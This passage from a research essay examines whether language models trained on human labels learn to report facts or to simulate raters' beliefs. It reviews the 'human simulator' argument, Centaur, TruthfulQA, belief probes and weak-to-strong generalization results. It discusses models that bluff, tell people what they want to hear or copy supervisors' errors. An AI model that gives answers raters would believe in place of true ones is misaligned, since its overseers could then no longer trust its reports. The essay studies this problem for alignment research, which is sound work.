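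The follow-up gives two cases in which the model of people wouldn't help an honest system. In the first, the world model predicts people by simulating their neurons. It could then predict what they say without representing the meanings of words in a form the rest of the system could use. This seems unlikely for a language model, which learns about people from what they write.

In the other case, the world model represents how people put facts into words, including their mistakes. The simplest way to reuse this representation is to copy all of it, and a system that did so would repeat the mistakes as a human simulator does. This is a better reply to the objection because it fits how language models learn. People call a video real when they believe it is, even if it is a good fake. A model that learned the word "real" from such descriptions might apply it to whatever people would believe is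 real.

On the other hand, text contains corrections, investigations and arguments about which videos are fake, so a model has some evidence of the difference between being real and seeming real. How many extra bits it would take to separate the meanings of words from people's mistakes in using them is an empirical question. Even if pretraining closed the gap completely, neither way of answering would have an advantage, so something else would still have to favour the honest one.

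### Is the truth just as easy to find?

A system can also reuse what it knows about the facts. To predict what a rater will believe, it often has to work out what happened and then what the rater could see of it. The facts also help with many more predictions than a rater's opinion of them does. If a network represents "the diamond is gone" as plainly as "people think the diamond is there", a pointer to the fact should be about as short as a pointer to the opinion.

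In the simplest case that Christiano and colleagues consider, a single neuron in the network tracks whether the diamond is in the room. Researchers could find this neuron by inspecting the network, or train a reporter with a penalty for complexity so that it learns to read the neuron. They might instead find a neuron that tracks whether people think the diamond is there, but Christiano and colleagues suggest that researchers could recognize it by its connections to other neurons. For example, a neuron for people's beliefs should respond to a change in the camera's picture even when the diamond stays where it is.

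They reply that in the hard cases, a familiar concept might correspond to a very complicated function of the network's activity, in the worst case one more complicated than the predictor itself. A reporter could then easily make up the structure that researchers were hoping to find. This is less of a problem for opinions, because a forecast of what someone will say is already in words, however strange the rest of the world model is.

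Christiano and colleagues think language models might mostly use human concepts but also do some of their thinking in alien ways that have no short explanation. They add that models could become harder to understand as they surpass people. It would then become less clear whether a model was using words to express what it had worked out or to predict what a person would say.

The truth is probably easier to find in a network for some subjects than for others. A network may represent the location of a famous city plainly, but represent the effects of an unfamiliar chemical only in a form that nobody can read. Researchers can check what they find only on questions whose answers they know, and these are likely to be the questions on which the truth is easiest to find. Success on these questions would refute the claim that models can represent only human opinion, but it would be weaker evidence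 about questions that people can't answer.

Even if a model could find the truth and people's opinion equally easily, systematic mistakes in the labels would still favor learning the opinion.

### Does training look for the shortest description?

Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, adjusts them in small steps without comparing the lengths of finished rules, so it might still easily reach a rule that takes many bits to describe.

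Christiano suggests approximating gradient descent as a method that prefers solutions close to the network's starting weights, with distance measured by adding up the squares of all the changes. Under this measure, many tiny changes can cost less than one large one. Suppose that pointing to the raters' opinion means changing a single weight by 1, which gives a squared distance of 1. Suppose that honest answering means changing 10,000 weights by 0.005 each. The squared distance is then

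10,000 × 0.005² = 0.25

The honest solution takes much longer to describe, but it is closer to where training starts. If each weight had to change by 0.02 instead, the squared distance would be 4, and the pointer would be closer.

The best reply is that the reuse argument doesn't depend on description length. It only requires that training can reuse machinery the network already has more easily than it can build something new. Developers rely on this when they teach a pretrained network a new task with few examples. But this supports reuse in general, and a network that has learned about both people and facts could reuse either.

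If a network starts answering questions while it is still bad at predicting people, a rule based on the facts might become established first, as with simple aims learned early in training. If developers add question answering to a network that already predicts people well, it can learn either that rule or one based on predicting what people would say from the start.

Speed may matter as well, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator has to compute everything a person would infer, even to answer one simple question, while a direct translator may be able to look the answer up. The direct translator could lose this advantage if looking up the answer meant combining a huge number of the predictor's variables, or if the predictor had already computed what people would say, since the simulator could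 then look up its answer too.

Researchers could test the reuse argument by training, on the same labels, networks that differ mainly in how much they have already learned about the raters. If reuse causes the copying, the networks that have learned more about the raters should make more of the raters' mistakes in situations the labels never covered. The extra information would make no difference to a network that had learned only a surface rule from the labels, such as "longer is better".

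## How well do language models represent human mistakes?

The reuse argument is that training on raters' labels can turn a network's existing ability to predict human mistakes into a tendency to make them. A physics teacher can predict that many pupils will expect a heavy ball to fall faster than a light one without believing it herself, while a pupil who makes this mistake may not know that others make it too. Language models can likewise predict human errors when asked to, or make such errors when someone only wants the right answer.

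### Centaur

The best-known test of prediction is *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), which tuned a language model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-101, contains 160 experiments rewritten as text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Some participants chose between slot machines, while others memorised letters or picked the odd one out of three objects. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what the participant saw and which key they pressed on every turn.

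Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had pretrained. They added new weights, amounting to 0.15 per cent of the original number, and trained only those. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses.

Centaur was trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested on the rest. The average loss, again a negative logarithm, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for untuned Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for particular experiments. These losses correspond to average probabilities of 64, 56 and 57 per cent for the participants' actual responses. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

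Untuned Llama's score is also relevant to the reuse argument. The model had no training on Psych-101, yet it nearly matched the specialised models by drawing on its pretraining, the instructions and the participant's earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues then changed the tasks. Psych-101 contains an experiment about spaceships that travel to other planets for treasure, and they tested Centaur on a version about magic carpets. They also tested it on a game with three slot machines, although the training data had only games with two machines or with four or more. The largest change was a switch to logical reasoning questions based on a law school admission test, a kind of task they had kept out of Psych-101. The table converts their results into probabilities in the same way. Figures are comparable only within a row, because people's responses are harder to predict in some tasks than in others.

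| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

These averages cover every kind of choice, including correct answers and matters of taste, so they don't show how well Centaur predicts mistakes. Another test comes closer to measuring that. It used an earlier study in which people tried to predict how either humans or an artificial agent would play simple economic games. Centaur predicted the humans with 64 per cent accuracy but the artificial agent with only 35 per cent, and the people in the original study had also predicted humans more accurately than the agent.

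A choice can also be predictable without being a mistake. In another experiment, participants compared two products using ratings from four experts, whose reliabilities were 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that a simple rule about counting positive ratings got wrong. In one of them, the participant followed the best expert against the second and third, while the fourth liked both products. If the percentages are the experts' chances of being right, and their errors are independent, the evidence for each product is

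best expert: ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

second and third experts: ln(0.8 / 0.2) + ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 2.23

The two products are almost equally good on this evidence, so following the best expert was hardly an error.

### Does Centaur respond to the task?

People's choices in a long experiment resemble their earlier ones, so a model can predict many of them without considering the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from these patterns. Centaur beat specialised models even without the task description, but did worse than them on other tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

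*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. The researchers deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the key presses remained. However, it predicted people significantly better with the original text than with any altered version.

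The researchers conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Its failure to follow the misleading instruction to press J is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do. If the transcript shows someone pressing several different keys, that person is evidently not following the instruction, so good predictions shouldn't follow it either.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They removed parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' predictive ability remained:

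R = (ln k − loss with parts removed) / (ln k − loss with the full text)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if the model's loss is zero and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

Without the instructions, R still averaged 0.84 across eight models. It fell to −0.12 when the researchers also replaced what participants had seen and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". It was −0.26 when they left only a minimal instruction and the choices. The choice history was enough on the two sequential tasks where the earlier critique had found this, but not on average.

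A model that relied only on past choices would have kept its accuracy throughout, so these models must use what participants saw. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because a negative R means that the models did worse than guessing, which suggests that the altered text misled them as well as removing information. The experiment also doesn't show whether Centaur, which is at least five times larger than any of these models, relies on the same information.

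### Behaving like a person

A model may predict a person's individual choices well but behave quite unlike a person when it makes its own. Suppose someone has 100 turns on two slot machines and switches once, after the better machine stops paying. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, and misses only the switch, which is the choice that shows learning. A model that played the game by this rule would never switch.

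Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar problem when they let Centaur play using its own earlier choices. One of two machines paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after 50 turns. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine. An ordinary Llama model adapted more convincingly, even though it was worse at predicting single choices. The choices being predicted came from a standard mathematical model of learning, so the prediction test doesn't directly compare Centaur with people.

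The other two tests did use human data. In the horizon task, people try the less promising machine more often when they have six turns left than when they have one, but Centaur didn't show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur won about as many points as people in this task (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two groups measured exploration differently, so both findings may be correct, but a model that wins as much as people do on average doesn't necessarily play the way they do.

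In the third test, participants sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. People sometimes stick with the old rule or abandon the right one. Centaur made both errors much more often than people did, so copying human mistakes does not explain all of its errors.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the related criticism that Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The memory difference matters for simulating raters because they forget things that are still in a model's input. The critique also objects that successful prediction doesn't explain human thought. This is a serious objection to Centaur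 as a theory of the mind, but the reuse argument only requires a model that predicts raters, even if it works differently from them.

The developers of Centaur had not replied to Live Science's questions about the criticism of Centaur's grasp of instructions when the article was published. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, later reported that tuning improved Centaur's predictions on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is some evidence against the suspicion that Centaur merely learned the quirks of its training experiments, but it doesn't address the problems that appear when Centaur acts on its own choices.

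Such transfer may depend on a model's size. Oh and Gobet tuned fourteen models ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. All fourteen beat the best untuned model in the study on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new experiments. That untuned model had 14 billion parameters, so most of the tuned models were at a disadvantage because they were smaller. Still, after tuning, size mattered much more on new experiments than on familiar ones. Since the reuse argument is about unfamiliar situations, tests on familiar experiments could make small models look better at predicting people than they are.

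### Models that expect people to be rational

Centaur was trained on millions of human choices, but most language models have no such training. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that language models overestimate how rational people are, which is evidence that ordinary models don't already represent human error accurately.

In one example from Psych-101, a participant can take 3 points for certain or gamble on an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but the participant takes the 3 points. A model built on the assumption that people maximise their average winnings would wrongly predict the gamble.

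If a system used an over-rational model of people to answer questions, it would probably leave out many of their careless mistakes. But like the improved simulator in the vault report, it could keep their blind spots, because even a perfectly rational owner would trust a convincing picture of the diamond. So although the model predicts people's biases badly, it may still predict well what they will believe when the evidence is misleading.

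Training a language model to be an assistant may strengthen this assumption of rationality. Binz and colleagues (2026) collected Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. They compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stages that teach models to follow instructions or to reason step by step. In almost every comparison, the post-trained version predicted people's responses less accurately.

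The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But they grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the pretrained models became better at predicting people. The differences were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may capture human biases in reasoning, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

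Overconfidence in post-trained models is another possible explanation, but not a complete one. People vary, so a model that gives nearly all the probability to one response is penalized heavily whenever someone chooses another. Overconfidence alone wouldn't change how often the model's top choice matches people's, and the researchers found that it matched less often after post-training.

Post-trained models may still have knowledge of human error despite these results. The test gives a model a transcript and measures the probability it assigns to the participant's next response. A pretrained model simply continues the transcript, while an assistant may assign more probability to the answer it would give as correct. The assistant might still predict the mistake if explicitly asked what a typical person would do. If so, later training on raters' labels could still use that knowledge.

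Binz and colleagues also gave the models details about each participant, such as age, nationality and education. This hardly helped, changing the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The result casts doubt on models' ability to simulate a particular rater from a description. A human simulator trained on labels from many raters wouldn't need that ability, because it could do well by predicting errors that most raters share.

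### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures mistakes that a model makes without being asked to make them. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects including health, law, finance and politics. The best model tested answered truthfully 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. Many of the models' false answers matched popular misconceptions.

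The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on other language tasks. Lin and colleagues had expected this pattern if the false answers came from the training text, because a larger model can imitate that text more closely. They concluded that making models larger was a less promising way to improve truthfulness than training them on objectives other than imitating web text.

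The comparison with people shows that the models weren't simulating a typical person answering the question. If they had learned from answers like those of the people in the study, the most common answer would usually have been true. Text on the web is a different sample, because people who don't believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck rarely write about it, while stories and jokes repeat the superstition. A model can learn that a certain question usually precedes a certain false answer without representing anyone's beliefs. The study is good evidence that models learned human falsehoods from text, but weak evidence that they did so through a general model of people.

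Its scores describe GPT-3, GPT-2 and other models of that period, none of which had the extensive post-training of today's assistants. According to Binz and colleagues, other research has found that newer, more heavily post-trained models tend to behave more rationally and show less of the human-like bias of early models. So the finding about size doesn't show that more capable models generally repeat more misconceptions. A high score on the original questions would also be hard to interpret now, because the questions have been public since 2021 and a newer model may have seen them and their answers in training.

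### Where do a model's biases come from?

When an assistant shows a human-like bias, the bias may come from its raters, or it may have been there before anyone rated its answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tried to separate three possible sources of such biases: pretraining, instruction-tuning data, and chance differences between training runs. The study measured biases in the models' own responses, so it concerns mistakes that models make without being asked to.

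The researchers listed each model's scores on different biases, which they call a bias vector, and examined which models had similar lists. Suppose two pretrained models, A and B, are each instruction-tuned on two datasets, 1 and 2. The table gives invented scores for two well-known biases. Framing is being swayed by the wording of a choice, and anchoring is being pulled towards a number that happens to come first.

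| Pretrained model | Tuning data | Framing | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The Euclidean distance between the bias scores of the two versions of A is 0.14, compared with 0.71 between the versions of A and B tuned on dataset 1. Sharing a pretrained model therefore makes the biases much more similar than sharing tuning data does, which suggests that pretraining is their main source. Repeating the tuning with a different random starting point would show how much the scores vary by chance.

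*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* concludes that pretraining is the main cause of the biases and that chance adds a small amount of variation. Later training could still make models less human-like, because a bias that originates in pretraining can then become weaker or stronger. But the finding makes it harder to attribute an assistant's human-like mistakes to its raters. To show that a model copied a mistake from its raters, researchers need to compare the model with itself before it learned from their labels, or with a version that learned from different labels.

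### Separate representations of fact and belief

A model's answers can't always show whether it distinguishes what is true from what someone believes. Researchers can look for this distinction in the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) did so with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a particular fact from those numbers.

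If x is the list of numbers that describes the activity in one part of the network, a typical probe computes

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where w · x is a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by fitting the probe to labelled examples. They leave the network itself unchanged, and because the probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the information is already in a fairly accessible form.

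Testing whether a model represents beliefs separately from facts requires examples where the two differ. Suppose Mara leaves her keys in a drawer, and her brother moves them to a shelf. In half the stories she watches him do it, and in the other half she is out of the room. One probe is trained to predict where the keys are, and another to predict where Mara thinks they are. If the network represented only where the keys are, the second probe would be right about half the time, because it would have to guess whether she saw the move. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* concludes that models represent their own beliefs and those of others.

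This supports a part of the reuse argument that experiments on biases don't test. A human simulator has to work out what the vault's owner will wrongly believe, much as a reader does with Mara. But the study also supports the objection that the truth may be as easy to find as people's opinion of it.

Probes can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it to choose its answers. A probe can also pick up something that accompanies a belief, such as a mention that Mara was out of the room. Researchers can test for this by changing the wording of the stories. They can then alter the activity that the probe reads. If the model's answers about Mara change while its answers about the keys stay the same, that is better evidence that the model uses the representation.

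False beliefs like Mara's are also easier to predict than many rater errors. The story describes what Mara saw, and anyone in her position would make the same mistake. To predict that a rater will overrate a confident answer, a model needs to know something about how people judge evidence, which may not be in its input. So success with stories like Mara's fits the finding that models expect people to be more rational than they are, because even a perfectly rational Mara would look in the drawer.

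## Do strong models trained on flawed labels copy the flaws?

A network that represents both the facts and what people believe about them could learn to report either one when trained on people's labels. Christiano's 2021 blog post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes measuring how far honest answering extends by training a model on questions people can check, then testing it on questions they can't.

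### A test with French sentences

People can't mark answers they can't check, so Christiano proposes holding back from training some answers that people do know. His example is a language model that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. Bilingual speakers train it to answer English questions about French grammar and word meanings, but give it no answers about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps predict the next word. The bilingual speakers then ask it about tone and mark its answers.

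Christiano guessed that this version would fail. If someone asks whether an author is angry or sad, the model might reply that "en colère" means "angry". Even people who speak no French can see that a definition is the wrong kind of answer, and he thought the experiment more likely to work if they also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. The model would then either tell the truth about everything, or tell the truth about grammar and definitions but bluff about tone. He put the chance of a strong positive result at roughly 50 per cent.

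He was most interested in experiments with three to five categories of question, because he expected real systems to face only a few large jumps. One such jump is from questions that a thorough analysis can settle to questions that people never get right.

Christiano didn't expect models like GPT-3 to adopt a policy of telling people what they want to hear. If they failed the test, more ordinary problems would be the likely cause, and researchers could start to study those. If they passed, that policy would become his main reason for pessimism about later systems. He also worried that French was too easy a subject, since pretraining text contains many honest answers about French and few convincing bluffs. It would be better to test a model that played StarCraft and had never read about the game.

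### Weak supervisors and strong students

The labels in the French experiment are correct. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied what happens when labels are wrong because the labeller is less capable than the model. The researchers used a small language model in place of a human rater. They trained this weak supervisor on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best score it could reach, which they call the ceiling.

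Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points in the gap, for a score of 0.5. A student that gives every answer its supervisor would give scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1.

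The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, and the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

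| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% in some cases where student and supervisor were close in size |
| ChatGPT comparisons | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case, so they weren't simply copying. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language datasets but less of it in chess.

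The figures for ChatGPT comparisons mean something different because the "correct" label there was the human rater's choice. A reward model with a perfect score would therefore reproduce the raters' systematic errors. The low scores show that students were bad at recovering human preferences when trained on a small model's imitation of them, but they don't show whether a student would avoid human mistakes.

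In the main experiments, the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the results show whether models learn the flaws in their labels but give little evidence about whether those flaws persist off distribution. In one side experiment that did test models off distribution, Burns and colleagues trained them on easy chess puzzles with correct labels and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The models did about as well on the harder puzzles as they did without any puzzle training, or slightly worse. Since there were no wrong labels to copy, failure on harder questions doesn't by itself show that a model is copying errors.

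### How many of the supervisor's errors does the student repeat?

A student can recover half the gap and still repeat most of its supervisor's mistakes. In the example above, the supervisor gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Suppose the student gets all of the other 60 right. To reach 75, it needs to correct 15 of the supervisor's 40 errors, so it repeats the remaining 25 and agrees with the supervisor on 85 questions.

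Burns and colleagues found that the student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This means the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor is right on 60 questions and the student agrees with it on 85, they must share at least 25 wrong answers. The student might have made some of those errors anyway, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. But the ceiling model in the example, which was trained on correct labels, gets only 10 questions wrong, so this explains at most 10 of the student's 25 errors.

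Accuracy during training is further evidence of copying. On the ChatGPT comparisons, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data, so repeated exposure to the same wrong labels can't explain the fall. The student was apparently learning which kinds of question the supervisor got wrong. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct answers, which developers wouldn't have for questions they can't check. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, also warns against training for too long on weak labels.

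There was also evidence against copying. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors when data is limited. The vault calculation would predict this if pretraining made the model favor the truth at first and there were too few labels to reverse that. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues would expect ordinary training to produce perfect imitation of the supervisor.

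### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding what they call a confidence loss. In ordinary training, the target for each question is the probability that the supervisor gave to "yes". The new target mixes this with the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer

The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. At α = 0.75, the target is

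0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

Ordinary training would have lowered the student's answer from 0.8 towards 0.3, whereas this target raises it slightly. To keep the student from drifting towards the same answer for everything, the researchers set the rounding cut-off so that half the answers in each batch became 1.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The student agreed with its supervisor less, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few cases, it agreed with the true labels more often than with the supervisor's labels. The method helped little or did some harm when the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor.

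Other methods helped on particular tasks. In chess, passing labels up through two models of intermediate size worked better than training the student directly on the weakest model's labels. On the ChatGPT comparisons, students recovered 10 to 20 per cent more of the gap if they first learned to predict the conversation text, without labels showing which replies people preferred.

The confidence loss strengthens whatever answer the student already favours. This helps if pretraining has led the student to favour the true answer, but if the student already favoured the answer a rater would give, the loss would presumably strengthen that.

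### Errors that are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. Their student models had not learned to predict the small language models that supervised them, but future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Such systems might imitate human errors much more easily than these students imitated their supervisors' errors. Pretraining may also have helped the students by exposing them to human answers to similar questions, and it won't help in this way with questions that no person has answered.

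They checked the second concern with two image networks that had never been trained on category labels before. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6 per cent accuracy, provided the labels. The students reached 60.7 and 64.2 per cent, recovering 58 and 42 per cent of the gap. So a student can beat its supervisor without having seen human answers to the task.

To study imitation, the researchers created supervisors whose errors were easy to predict. A language model computed a list of numbers for each science question in a set. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of the list, while the student used all of it. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.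 When they added random errors to the predictable ones, the student avoided most of the random errors but copied the predictable ones.

They also tried different kinds of errors on the language datasets while keeping the error rate fixed. When they mislabelled the longest questions, the students learned those errors much faster than the errors of a real weak model. Two supervisors with the same accuracy could therefore produce very different students.

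In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question saying whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by reading this sentence. With ordinary training, the average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with a margin of error of 0.108.

This is the closest of their experiments to the reuse argument, because the supervisor's answer was written in the question. The student copied the supervisor almost completely, even though its pretraining had given it the ability to do much better. But a real rater's opinion isn't written in the question, and the dispute is about how easily a model can infer it. The test questions also included the supervisor's verdict, so the experiment didn't test the student off distribution. An off-distribution version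 could attach false verdicts to questions that the supervisor had always judged correctly.

Burns and colleagues used no human supervisors. They suggest checking their results by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest available models.

### Which errors get through

Later theory explains why accuracy alone doesn't determine how much damage a supervisor's errors do. The simplest case is a student that fits a weighted sum of d features to n labels, with no prior knowledge. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) derives its expected error exactly:

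error = B + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

Here B is the part due to the supervisor's systematic error, and τ² is the variance of its random error. More labels shrink only the random part, as when averaging raters' scores. If the student learned instead from real outcomes with random variance σ², B would be zero and σ² would replace τ².

Suppose there are 20 features, B is 0.02, τ² is 0.25 and σ² is 1. The table compares the two sources of labels.

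| Number of labels | Error with supervisor's labels | Error with real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 121 | 0.070 | 0.200 |
| 771 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 2,021 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

The supervisor's steadier labels are better than the noisy outcomes for small datasets but worse for large ones. A developer who compared the two on a small sample could therefore choose the source that does worse in full training.

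The formula assumes that new examples resemble the training data, but it also indicates what happens off distribution. Suppose the supervisor's only systematic mistake is giving too much weight to an answer's length. With enough labels, the student learns the same excess weight. If the lengths of new answers are spread five times as widely around the same average, B becomes 25 times as large. Such a student keeps the error in new situations and makes larger mistakes as those situations become more extreme.

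This student copies the error because it has no other information to use. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that students in simple models can beat their supervisors in three ways. A student with a stronger penalty on large weights can smooth out noise that the supervisor had fitted. A student can also do better because its penalty is better suited to the true answer. In the third case, the student learns the easy features of a task from the supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for features that the supervisor can't capture. This case is the most similar to the experiments with GPT-4. In all three, the student's own tendencies have to favor the correct answer where the supervisor is wrong.

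*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes the student's learning rule as a filter on the supervisor's errors. Suppose one supervisor has a mean squared error of 0.20, of which the filter lets through 0.15, and another has an error of 0.30, of which it lets through 0.05. The second supervisor is less accurate but produces the better student. Developers can't tell from unlabelled data how much error will get through, so they need some correct labels to choose between supervisors. If human raters' errors are easy for a language model to learn, even very accurate raters could be worse supervisors than their accuracy suggests.

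### When supervisor and student share mistakes

A student model can improve on its supervisor only where it has information the supervisor lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that starts at 60 per cent accuracy can reach 75 per cent by learning from a supervisor at 70 per cent. Out of 100 questions, the student might initially be right on 20 of the 30 that the supervisor gets wrong, so at least one of the two models is right on 90. If the student is right only on questions the supervisor also gets right, it adds no correct answers to the supervisor's 70.

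The researchers tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. The training and test questions came from the same tasks. Before training each student, they measured how similar its mistakes were to its supervisor's. Greater similarity went with a smaller gain from training, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35, so much of the raw correlation reflects how far apart the models were in ability.

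The study also found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. This matters for plans to have one AI system supervise another, and it may also apply to human raters. If a language model has learned its raters' misconceptions from text, training on their labels would not correct them.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a systematic error with a known cause. Suppose a supervisor has seen thousands of photos of cows on grass but only a few of cows on beaches, so it uses the grass to recognise a cow. It will then give the student wrong labels for many of the beach photos. The student's data may have the same imbalance or a different one. If the student recognised the cows on beaches despite the wrong labels, that would be evidence against copying.

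Liu and colleagues found cases where ordinary training on the supervisor's labels failed, and proposed a second round of training on only the examples where the student is most confident. The second round improved results consistently and substantially on several benchmarks, and no one had to identify the unusual examples. Unusual cases are rare in such data but not absent, so these benchmarks are a milder test than a completely new kind of question would be.

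### Supervisors outside their expertise

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor trained on ordinary images with correct labels, then labelled a different kind of image for the student. One set of tests used ImageNet-C, which contains photos degraded by effects such as blur and noise. The student was less accurate than its supervisor in 11 of those 19 cases.

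A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would be exactly as accurate, so copying alone can't explain a student that does worse. The student may have learned a cruder version of the supervisor's mistakes and applied it more widely, as a reward model might with the rule "longer is better". *Trust Functions* (2026) points to confidently wrong labels, which can completely destabilise a student's training when the data changes. People who confidently judge work outside their expertise would create the same problem. The paper proposes learning when to trust the supervisor.

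In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025), student models learned to rate video quality from the scores of weaker supervisor models. After training on 27,000 videos, the students were 0.15 per cent worse than their supervisors on familiar kinds of video, but 6.05 per cent better on average on unfamiliar kinds. They would not have had this advantage if they had copied their supervisors' errors on the unfamiliar videos.

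The two studies are compatible because the distribution shift occurred at different stages. In the image study, the supervisor was off distribution when it produced the labels, so the training data contained more errors. In the video study, the students saw the unfamiliar videos only in testing and could rely on what they had learned in pretraining. But the correct answers in video quality are averages of human opinions. The students became better at predicting what viewers think, so the study can't show whether they avoided mistakes that most viewers make.

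### Reward models on unfamiliar questions

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models off distribution. They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a model on one dataset in each pair and tested it on the other. The model had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time. Most experiments used Meta's LLaMA-30B.

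In some pairs, the training and test tasks were simply very different, and the model did well on these. After training only on Python programming, it chose the better answer to 84 per cent of questions about American history. It also did well on much harder visual puzzles after training on easy ones.

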